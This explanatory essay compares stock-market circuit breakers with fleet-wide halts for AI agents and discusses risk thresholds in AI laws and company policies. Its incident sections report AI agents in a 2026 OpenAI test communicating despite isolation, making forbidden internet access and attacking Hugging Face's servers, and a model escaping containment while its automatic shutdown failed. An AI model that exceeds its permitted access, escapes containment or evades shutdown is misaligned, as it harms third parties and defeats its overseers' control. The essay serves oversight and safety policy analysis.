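A limit on how often a failure may happen can't reduce the harm from one that has already begun, but the operator may still be able to do so by stopping every copy of the AI. Stock exchanges have had rules since 1988, known as circuit breakers, that halt trading across the whole market when share prices fall by a set amount.

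### From the 1987 crash to today's rules

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. A presidential task force concluded that the disorder had acted as a makeshift circuit breaker, and argued that it was far better to plan halts in advance than to leave them to "chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how circuit breaker rules have changed since then.

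| Rules from | Falls that halt trading | Longest halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points (then 12%), 400 points (19%) | 1 hour, 2 hours |
| January 1997 | 350 points (then about 5.4%), 550 points (8.5%) | 30 minutes, 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 1 hour, 2 hours, rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13%, 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

The early triggers were set in points, so they became more sensitive as share prices rose. When the breaker first halted trading, on 27 October 1997, a fall of 350 points was only 4.54%, and the Dow had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, but prices kept falling, and 24 minutes later the second trigger closed the market for the day. Regulators and exchanges agreed that neither fall had justified a halt.

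The next set of triggers proved too high. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes and recovered within minutes, without reaching the 10% trigger. Even if it had, the 10% halt didn't apply after 2:30 p.m., and the crash began at 2:32. The fall ended at about 2:45, when a separate safeguard paused trading for five seconds in a major futures contract, a bet on the future level of share prices. The timing suggests that a very short pause might help, though the fall may have ended for other reasons.

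The current rules measure the fall in the S&P 500, a broader index, from the previous day's close. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m., while the 20% halt can happen at any time.

### The four halts of March 2020

The current breaker halted trading four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
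| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, asked the exchanges to review these halts. Their working group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became less volatile after trading resumed. More than 9,000 stocks and similar securities stopped trading, and all the S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

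The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, studied the same halts using detailed trading data. According to DerivSource, the group found that returns stabilised on average and selling pressure eased after trading resumed.

Both studies come from organisations that represent exchanges, and neither can rule out that prices would have settled on those four days without a halt. Still, the review shows that an industry can stop and restart thousands of connected markets on short notice.

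### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A halt could help when investors sell mainly because they expect others to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this kind of selling to a bank run. But the prospect of a halt might start a rush to sell, because anyone who waits too long will be unable to. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the effect arises without anyone panicking. An investor who has borrowed money to buy shares can normally limit his losses by selling as prices fall. He can't do that during a halt, so he needs to reduce his holding before it starts. More cautious investors will buy his shares only at a lower price, because they won't be able to sell during the halt either. As investors anticipate this, prices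 become more volatile near the trigger, which makes a halt more likely.

A simple calculation shows how much volatility can matter. If an index moves at random, the chance that it falls by a further d percentage points at some time in the next half hour is

P = 2 × (1 − Φ(d/s))

where s is the standard deviation of its movement over that half hour, and Φ(x) is the chance that a normally distributed variable is less than x standard deviations above its average. Suppose the index is down 6%, one point short of the trigger. If s is one point, the chance of a halt is 32%. If fear of the halt doubles s to two points, the chance rises to 62%, although no bad news has arrived.

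Chen and colleagues report that data from real markets support their predictions. However, markets that are falling quickly tend to be volatile with or without a breaker, so the breaker's effect is hard to isolate. In a draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the researchers also say that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much they trade to share risks and how much they trade on irrational speculation.

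China's experience seems to support the magnet effect. In January 2016 it introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. MIT Sloan reports that the breaker was triggered on two of its first four days and soon abolished. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, examines those two days, 4 and 7 January. Critics said that the thresholds were too low and too close together. After the first pause, investors who feared being unable to sell for the rest of the day had to act before the market fell another two percentage points.

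In 2016, an American advisory subcommittee cited China when it recommended raising the first US trigger to 10%. The MWCB Working Group later disagreed because it found no magnet effect at 7% or 13% in March 2020. The index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% trigger, and 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% trigger.

That is weak evidence against the magnet effect. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after sharp overnight falls in futures, so traders had little time to rush to sell before a halt. Only the halt on 18 March followed a gradual decline. Chinese and American traders also faced different rules, so the effect could exist in one market and be negligible in the other.

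The design of the trigger may matter too. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, another theoretical study, finds that a halt based on volatility instead of a price level reduces the effect.

Most AI failures wouldn't involve a rush of this kind. A faulty medical agent, for example, doesn't make more mistakes when a halt is near. Trading agents are an exception. If many copies of one model learned from past prices that it is profitable to sell before a halt, they could all sell as the trigger approached.

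### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had to stop a group of its own agents in July 2026, during an internal test of their ability to find and exploit security flaws. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

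| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity causes an internal service to fail, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| By 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service and resumed tests, and agents are exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
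| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day of the alert, eight days after the break-in. It then quarantined the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the main model involved. It also delayed training of its most advanced models. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion separately, and Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that Hugging Face credited its own AI with an important part in the detection.

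An earlier halt could have prevented the attack. The tests resumed after the July outage because OpenAI had repaired the service and made some security changes. But the people handling the outage didn't know how extensively the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. Like the Comet's return to service, the restart came before anyone understood the main problem.

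### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This kind of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued, while the largest planned runs remained on hold.

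OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also set out a rule for future halts. When monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

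Stopping an AI system quickly depends on a shutdown mechanism that works, as a failure on 20 September showed. A research model in a restricted training environment reached an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an alert came within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

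OpenAI then suspended training, testing and the use of tools for its most capable models. It said work would resume after it had checked its fixes and tried to defeat them. It also decided to start a new training run instead of continuing to train the model involved.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the failure, and announced this on 23 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now blocks internet access during this training until it considers its safeguards adequate. Its test agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still offered a connection. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that OpenAI had also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

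Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The article also says OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

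### What a fleet halt needs

Exchanges have a public trigger. The S&P 500 is recalculated every second, and decades of prices show how often a given trigger would have stopped trading. From 1962 to the 2021 review, the index fell 7% or more below the previous close on only 16 days. A developer has no comparable measure of how much harm its fleet is doing. It could count security alerts or reported injuries, but some harms produce neither for months.

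Any such count also has to allow for fleet size. A rule that halts a fleet after ten incidents in a day requires failures in 1% of 1,000 copies, but in only 0.01% of 100,000 copies. The rule would become too sensitive as the fleet grew, just as the Dow's point triggers did as the index rose.

Someone must also have the authority to stop every copy. The American rules bind all the country's stock exchanges, so traders can't get around a halt by moving to another exchange. OpenAI could stop the July tests because it was running them. A developer may also be able to cut off customers who reach its model over the internet, but not companies that have downloaded the model and run it on their own computers. In that case, halting the whole fleet would require every operator to cooperate, or a law that compels them to.

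People can be slow to carry out a halt even when the rule is clear. In March 2020 the main futures exchange halted trading by hand after hearing on a conference call that the stock market had halted. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in total during these delays over the four days. An agent that takes one action a second could take 9,000 actions in the two and a half hours that OpenAI's run continued in September.

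Practice can reveal such problems before an emergency. The systems that distribute American share prices run circuit breaker tests four times a year, and each exchange must join at least two. An AI developer could similarly stop a real group of copies regularly and measure how long the last one takes to stop. According to the SEC, the exchanges have also agreed to review their breaker after any 5% market fall, so they can learn from falls that don't trigger it.

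Stock markets restart after a fixed time, but an AI fleet probably shouldn't. Fifteen minutes may be enough for investors to take in the news, but a software fault will still be there when the halt ends. Before restarting, the operator needs evidence that it has found the cause and that the fix works. It could then restart a few copies first, much as futures exchanges now reopen five minutes before the stock market to give investors some prices to go by.

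Finally, the copies need to stop in a safe state. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt, but they still own them. But a medical agent that stops halfway through changing a patient's drugs may leave the patient with neither the old drug nor the new one, and San Francisco's stalled robotaxis blocked an ambulance. Each agent's designers have to decide beforehand whether it should stop immediately, finish its current step or hand over to a person.

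### When a halt does more harm than the fault

Halting a fleet that people depend on is itself a simultaneous failure and can harm them as much as an outage. OpenAI's pauses are a poor guide to this harm because they mainly affected internal work, though the company said they caused expensive delays to its research.

Fleet B's 1,000 medical agents show how false alarms can outweigh the benefit of halting. The fault they share kills all 1,000 patients once in 1,000 years, or one person a year on average. Suppose, generously, that the fault always gives enough warning for a halt to save them. Each halt kills two patients if they have no other care while it lasts, or 0.1 on average if doctors can take over quickly.

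| False alarms | Deaths a year if each halt kills two | Deaths a year if each halt kills 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten a year | 20 | 1 |
| One a year | 2 | 0.1 |
| One in ten years | 0.2 | 0.01 |

With one false alarm a year and no doctors to take over, the rule causes two deaths a year and prevents an average of one. Someone who counts every death equally would reject it. A regulator who squares the deaths in each event would adopt it, because the halts would score about 4 a year and the unchecked fault 1,000. Even an exponent of 1.2 favours halting, with scores of about 2.3 for the halts and 4 for the fault. Extra weight for large accidents can therefore justify a halt that is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

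If the doctors are available, the two sides no longer disagree, and the rule saves lives on average as long as there are fewer than about ten false alarms a year. An operator can also reduce the harm from a halt by stopping less of the fleet. American exchanges pause a single stock when its price moves too far, without closing the whole market. A developer could similarly stop only the copies with a suspect update, or stop every copy from prescribing drugs but let it keep monitoring patients.

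## How risk limits for AI fleets could count simultaneous harm

American stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall by a set amount. No AI law examined here sets a comparable limit on the harm a fleet may cause. Three American states require developers to plan for certain catastrophes, but they count only harm from a single incident.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

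- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. The law sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be. HSE's 2001 limit also started at about 50 deaths, but it included a maximum frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year.

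The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same test. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, an earlier version would have stopped developers from releasing a model that they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended act has no such ban. It also excludes falls in share value from property damage, so a market crash caused by trading agents might not count, however large.

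Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the law's definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The Illinois and New York laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules but does not assess whether the remaining risk is low enough.

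### Sixty deaths at once and sixty deaths apart

Suppose a frontier model causes 60 deaths. These laws would treat the deaths differently depending on what the model did and whether the deaths came from one incident.

| What the model did | 60 deaths in one incident | 60 deaths in separate incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped its developer's control | Counts as a catastrophe, and the developer reports it | Not a catastrophe, but the developer reports each death |
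| Carried out unsupervised cyberattacks that a user had asked for | Counts as a catastrophe, and the developer reports it | Not a catastrophe, and probably no duty to report |
| Made medical mistakes | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

The first row differs from the second because all three states require developers to report any death that results from loss of control of a frontier model. California gives developers 15 days to report, while New York and the Illinois Senate's version give them 72 hours. From 2027, California will also publish yearly summaries of the reported incidents, which could reveal a pattern in scattered deaths.

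The last row matters for the medical fleets because an agent that carelessly gives the wrong drug hasn't committed murder or necessarily escaped anyone's control. Fleet B could therefore kill 1,000 patients in a day without meeting the definition of a catastrophe.

None of the three laws defines a "single incident". If one cyberattack shut down a city's hospitals and 60 patients died over the next week, a court could reasonably treat the deaths as one incident because they had one cause. If a flaw led to one fatal attack a week for 60 weeks, the developer could argue that there were 60 incidents, even though the same flaw caused them all.

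### Limits that companies choose for themselves

The European Union leaves more of this to the developer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has a safety chapter for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* explains that the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the code set their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to release a model.

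CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that a company must set these criteria in advance, so it can't relax them just before a release. The criteria must also be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. Each company's criteria therefore determine whether 60 simultaneous deaths count for more than 60 separate ones.

A capability limit can easily leave out the size of the fleet. In a template for companies, METR gives the example of a limit based on whether a model can carry out cyberattacks autonomously. METR tells companies to consider the scale and probability of harm when they choose such a limit. But once they have chosen it, whether a model reaches it doesn't depend on how many copies are running.

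OpenAI and Anthropic also built their early safety policies around capabilities. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that these policies and Google DeepMind's were based mostly on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not on how likely that was. OpenAI's August 2026 rule for pausing risky work doesn't count victims either, since one agent's security breach can be enough to trigger a pause.

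### The case for limiting risk directly

Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of limit. A compute threshold is based on how much computation was used to train a model, and a capability threshold is based on what the model can do. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. Criterion lines and limits on expected deaths are both risk thresholds.

Their main argument for risk thresholds is that society wants to avoid harm itself, and computing power and capabilities are only rough indicators of it. A limit in deaths or dollars also lets a company compare different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and spend its safety budget consistently. If the company sets the limit before it estimates the risk, it can't decide afterwards that whatever it found is acceptable. The company can still choose the cheapest way to meet the limit.

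Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, and a strict limit would reward companies for producing low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a model could cause harm, and finally work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. The company would make most decisions using these capability thresholds, and risk estimates would inform those decisions without determining them.

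Existing limits for accidents with 1,000 deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so copying one from another industry wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. A company would also have to choose what period the limit covers, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies. A limit on deaths per year would treat 60 deaths in an hour the same as 60 spread over the year, so a regulator who wanted to distinguish them would need a separate limit on deaths per event.

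Two papers from 2025 disagree with parts of this approach. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues) includes "cascading, secondary, or simultaneous failures" in its definition of intolerable risk. But it also includes gradual harms, such as widespread discrimination by systems that many employers or public services use. Raman and colleagues criticise company policies for concentrating on single catastrophic events. They want limits with a safety margin for uncertain estimates, and would accept "good, not perfect" ones now.

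In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to AI companies setting the limits at all. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate risks and leave elected governments to decide which to accept.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard for safety-critical AI, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The medical fleets illustrate one such difference. If human doctors would have caused two deaths a year among the same 1,000 patients, both fleets would halve the number of deaths, but the doctors' mistakes would have been mostly separate, while fleet B's deaths would all happen at once.

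### Per agent, per model, per company or for all AI

The less a risk limit covers, the stricter it needs to be. Koessler and colleagues give an example from American rocket launches. Regulators used to set separate limits for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast, at 30 in a million each. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total allowed risk about the same.

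| Unit | What the limit could miss |
|---|---|
| One agent | Growth in the number of agents, and faults they share |
| One model, with all its copies | Faults that several models share |
| One company | Copies of its model that other companies run |
| All AI | No harm from AI, but nobody is responsible for meeting it |

As the calculation for 30,000 agents showed, a limit per agent-hour does little to restrain a large fleet. The problem with a limit for all AI is that someone has to divide it among companies. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals' models already cause, every company could behave recklessly because it expects the others to do so.

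The model is the most natural unit for shared faults, since a fleet consists of all its copies. But companies could still avoid a limit if the regulator judged each operator separately. Suppose engineers made fleet B's common fault so rare that it killed all 1,000 patients only once in 10 million years. The Dutch criterion line, which has a slope of 2, allows an accident of that size only once in a billion years, so the fleet would fail. But if ten legally separate companies each ran 100 of the copies, each would be judged on an accident that killed 100 patients, which the line allows once in 10 million years. All ten would pass, although the same fault would still kill all 1,000 patients at once.

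| What the regulator judges | Deaths per event | Frequency | Dutch limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in a billion years | 100 times too frequent |
| Each of ten companies | 100 | 1 in 10 million years | 1 in 10 million years | Just passes |

All ten companies pass, yet the same 1,000 patients would die on the same day. A real improvement, however, could exceed the limit. If the companies replaced the shared model with ten separately developed ones that failed independently, each as rarely as the original, no event would be likely to kill more than 100 people. But accidents that killed 100 people would happen ten times as often, so a regulator who judged all ten models together would find them ten times over the limit.

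Giving each company a tenth of the limit wouldn't fully solve this. Each could then cause 100 deaths once in 100 million years, which is still ten times as often as the line allows for the whole fleet. Dividing the limit by ten would work exactly if the line had a slope of 1. Companies gain more from splitting a fleet on paper when the line is steeper.

A better remedy is to count every copy that shares a fault, whoever operates it. Laws in California, New York and Illinois already add up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, so a large developer can't escape its duties by splitting into subsidiaries. A regulator could add up copies in the same way, but it would need to know how many are running. Even the developer may not know this for models that people download and run themselves.

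### Four limits applied to the two fleets

Each of the four views about simultaneous harm leads to a different kind of limit. To compare them, suppose a regulator would tolerate an average of two deaths a year from a fleet of 1,000 medical agents. That is 20 times the highest individual risk HSE would tolerate for a member of the public, but at HSE's figure both fleets would fail the first three tests below, which would hide the differences between them.

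1. **A steep criterion line.** Accidents that kill N or more people may happen no more than 2/N² times a year.
2. **A limit on expected harm.** The fleet may cause an average of two deaths a year, counting only direct deaths.
3. **A limit on total consequences.** The average is again two deaths a year, but it includes indirect deaths and leaves out deaths that repairs would prevent.
4. **A cap on accumulated harm.** The operator must report every death, and must stop the fleet for an outside review when the total since release reaches five.

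Only the third limit requires estimates of response, spread and learning. All the percentages in this table are assumptions.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deaths a year | 1 | 1 |
| Response: other patients who die because hospitals are overwhelmed (assumed) | None | 30% more |
| Spread: other patients who die because backups fail too (assumed) | None | 20% more |
| Learning: deaths that repairs prevent (assumed) | 50% fewer | None |
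| Total deaths a year | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The 30% is loosely based on the American study that linked nearly one in four COVID deaths to surges. That study counted deaths among the COVID patients themselves, but fleet B's patients die before anyone can treat them, so the 30% must represent harm to other people. The 20% and 50% are invented.

| Limit | Fleet A | Fleet B | What would change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
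| Steep line | Passes | Fails, 500 times too frequent | Fleet B passes if the exponent is about 1.1 or less |
| Expected harm | Passes | Passes | Either fleet fails if its fatal events are more than twice as frequent |
| Total consequences | Passes | Passes | Fleet B fails if its common fault indirectly kills more than 1,000 people |
| Accumulated harm | Reaches the cap after about 5 years | 99% likely to have no deaths in 10 years | Fleet A takes about 10 years if repairs prevent half its deaths |

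The choice of exponent matters more for fleet B than any plausible estimate of indirect deaths. With an exponent of 1.1, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as about 2,000 deaths. Someone who thinks that the disaster would indirectly kill another 1,000 people would reach the same figure without giving simultaneous deaths extra weight. With an exponent of 2, it counts as a million deaths, and nobody could reach that figure by estimating what an overloaded hospital does. (A regulator who used the steep line as well as the third limit would count some of the damage twice.)

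Whether fleet B passes the third limit depends mainly on the assumption about response. The 30% could be close to zero if the 1,000 patients live all over the country. If they all live in one city that depends on the same agent for its emergency care, the indirect deaths could conceivably outnumber the direct ones, and the fleet would fail.

Learning doesn't change which fleets pass at a limit of two deaths a year, because fleet A passes without it. At a stricter limit of 0.8 deaths a year, fleet A would pass if repairs prevented half its deaths and fail if they prevented none, while fleet B would fail either way. The 50% reduction assumes that some of fleet A's deaths share a cause and that someone notices it.

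The cap on accumulated harm restrains fleet A but gives almost no protection against fleet B, because the operator would reach the cap only after 1,000 people had died. The cap's advantage is that it uses actual deaths instead of an estimate. The reports would also help someone connect scattered cases, which nobody did in time with Horizon.

### Limits that need no exact probability

The first three limits all depend on knowing how often fleet B's common fault occurs. If the true frequency were 1 in 100 years instead of 1 in 1,000, the fleet would cause an expected ten deaths a year, five times the limit. But it would still have a 90% chance of causing no deaths in its first ten years, so a clean record would be only weak evidence for the 1-in-1,000 figure.

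Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of estimating risk the main argument against risk thresholds for AI. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about possible attackers and society's weak points. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts to estimate separate steps on the way to a disaster. This might make the estimates more honest, because a company would find it harder to arrange a convenient answer, but it wouldn't supply the missing data.

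A regulator could instead limit something it can count, most simply the size of the fleet. If no more than 50 patients at a time depended on one version of a model, a fault in that version couldn't directly kill more than 50 of them at once, however likely the fault was. A looser limit could use a range of probabilities. Suppose experts agree only that the yearly chance of a fault that kills every patient is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A limit of two expected deaths a year would then allow 20,000 copies on the optimistic estimate and 200 on the pessimistic one. A regulator who wanted the kind of safety margin that Raman and colleagues recommend would start with 200 and allow more as the evidence improved.

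Fleet size is also a better measure of the danger of simultaneous harm than those in current laws. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers a powerful model with ten users but not a smaller one running in ten thousand hospitals. Koessler and colleagues call computing power a very imperfect sign of risk and would use it only to decide which models need a closer look. Regulators could use the number of copies in the same way.

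Another option is to limit exposure, meaning how much irreversible harm the fleet could do before someone stops it. The most harmful actions it could take are

n × r × t

where n is the number of copies, r is the number of irreversible actions each may take per hour, and t is the number of hours from the start of the fault until the last copy stops. With 1,000 copies, one such action per copy every ten hours, and a halt within half an hour, the maximum is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 50. If the halt took two and a half hours, as it did after a person acknowledged OpenAI's alert in September 2026, the maximum would be 250. The operator could bring it back to 50 by requiring a doctor's approval for four out of five of these actions, provided that the doctors caught the errors.

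An operator can count copies, enforce a limit on their actions, and run regular drills to measure how long a halt takes. The uncertain part of t is how long people take to notice the fault. If nobody detects a flaw for a month, t is about 720 hours and the maximum rises to 72,000 actions. This limit therefore works best for sudden, obvious failures like fleet B's, and badly for slow ones like Horizon's.

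Regulators could also limit how fast a fleet grows, or require staged releases, for example by allowing an update on 1% of copies in the first week and 10% in the second. But staged releases miss faults that only a rare trigger sets off, so limits on speed can't replace a limit on the fleet's final size.

Keeping a fleet small or slow can also cause deaths. If a medical agent makes fewer fatal mistakes than the doctors it assists, patients face a higher risk while they wait for it. Suppose the agent cuts the yearly risk of a fatal mistake from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Keeping 800 patients off it for a year would then cause an average of 0.8 extra deaths. A regulator can set a size limit without knowing the exact probability of a shared fault, but needs a rough estimate to decide whether the limit is worth those deaths. At the pessimistic estimate of 1 in 100, the shared fault would kill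 an average of eight of those 800 patients a year, so the limit would save lives. At 1 in 10,000, it would kill an average of 0.08, and the limit would cause more deaths than it prevented.
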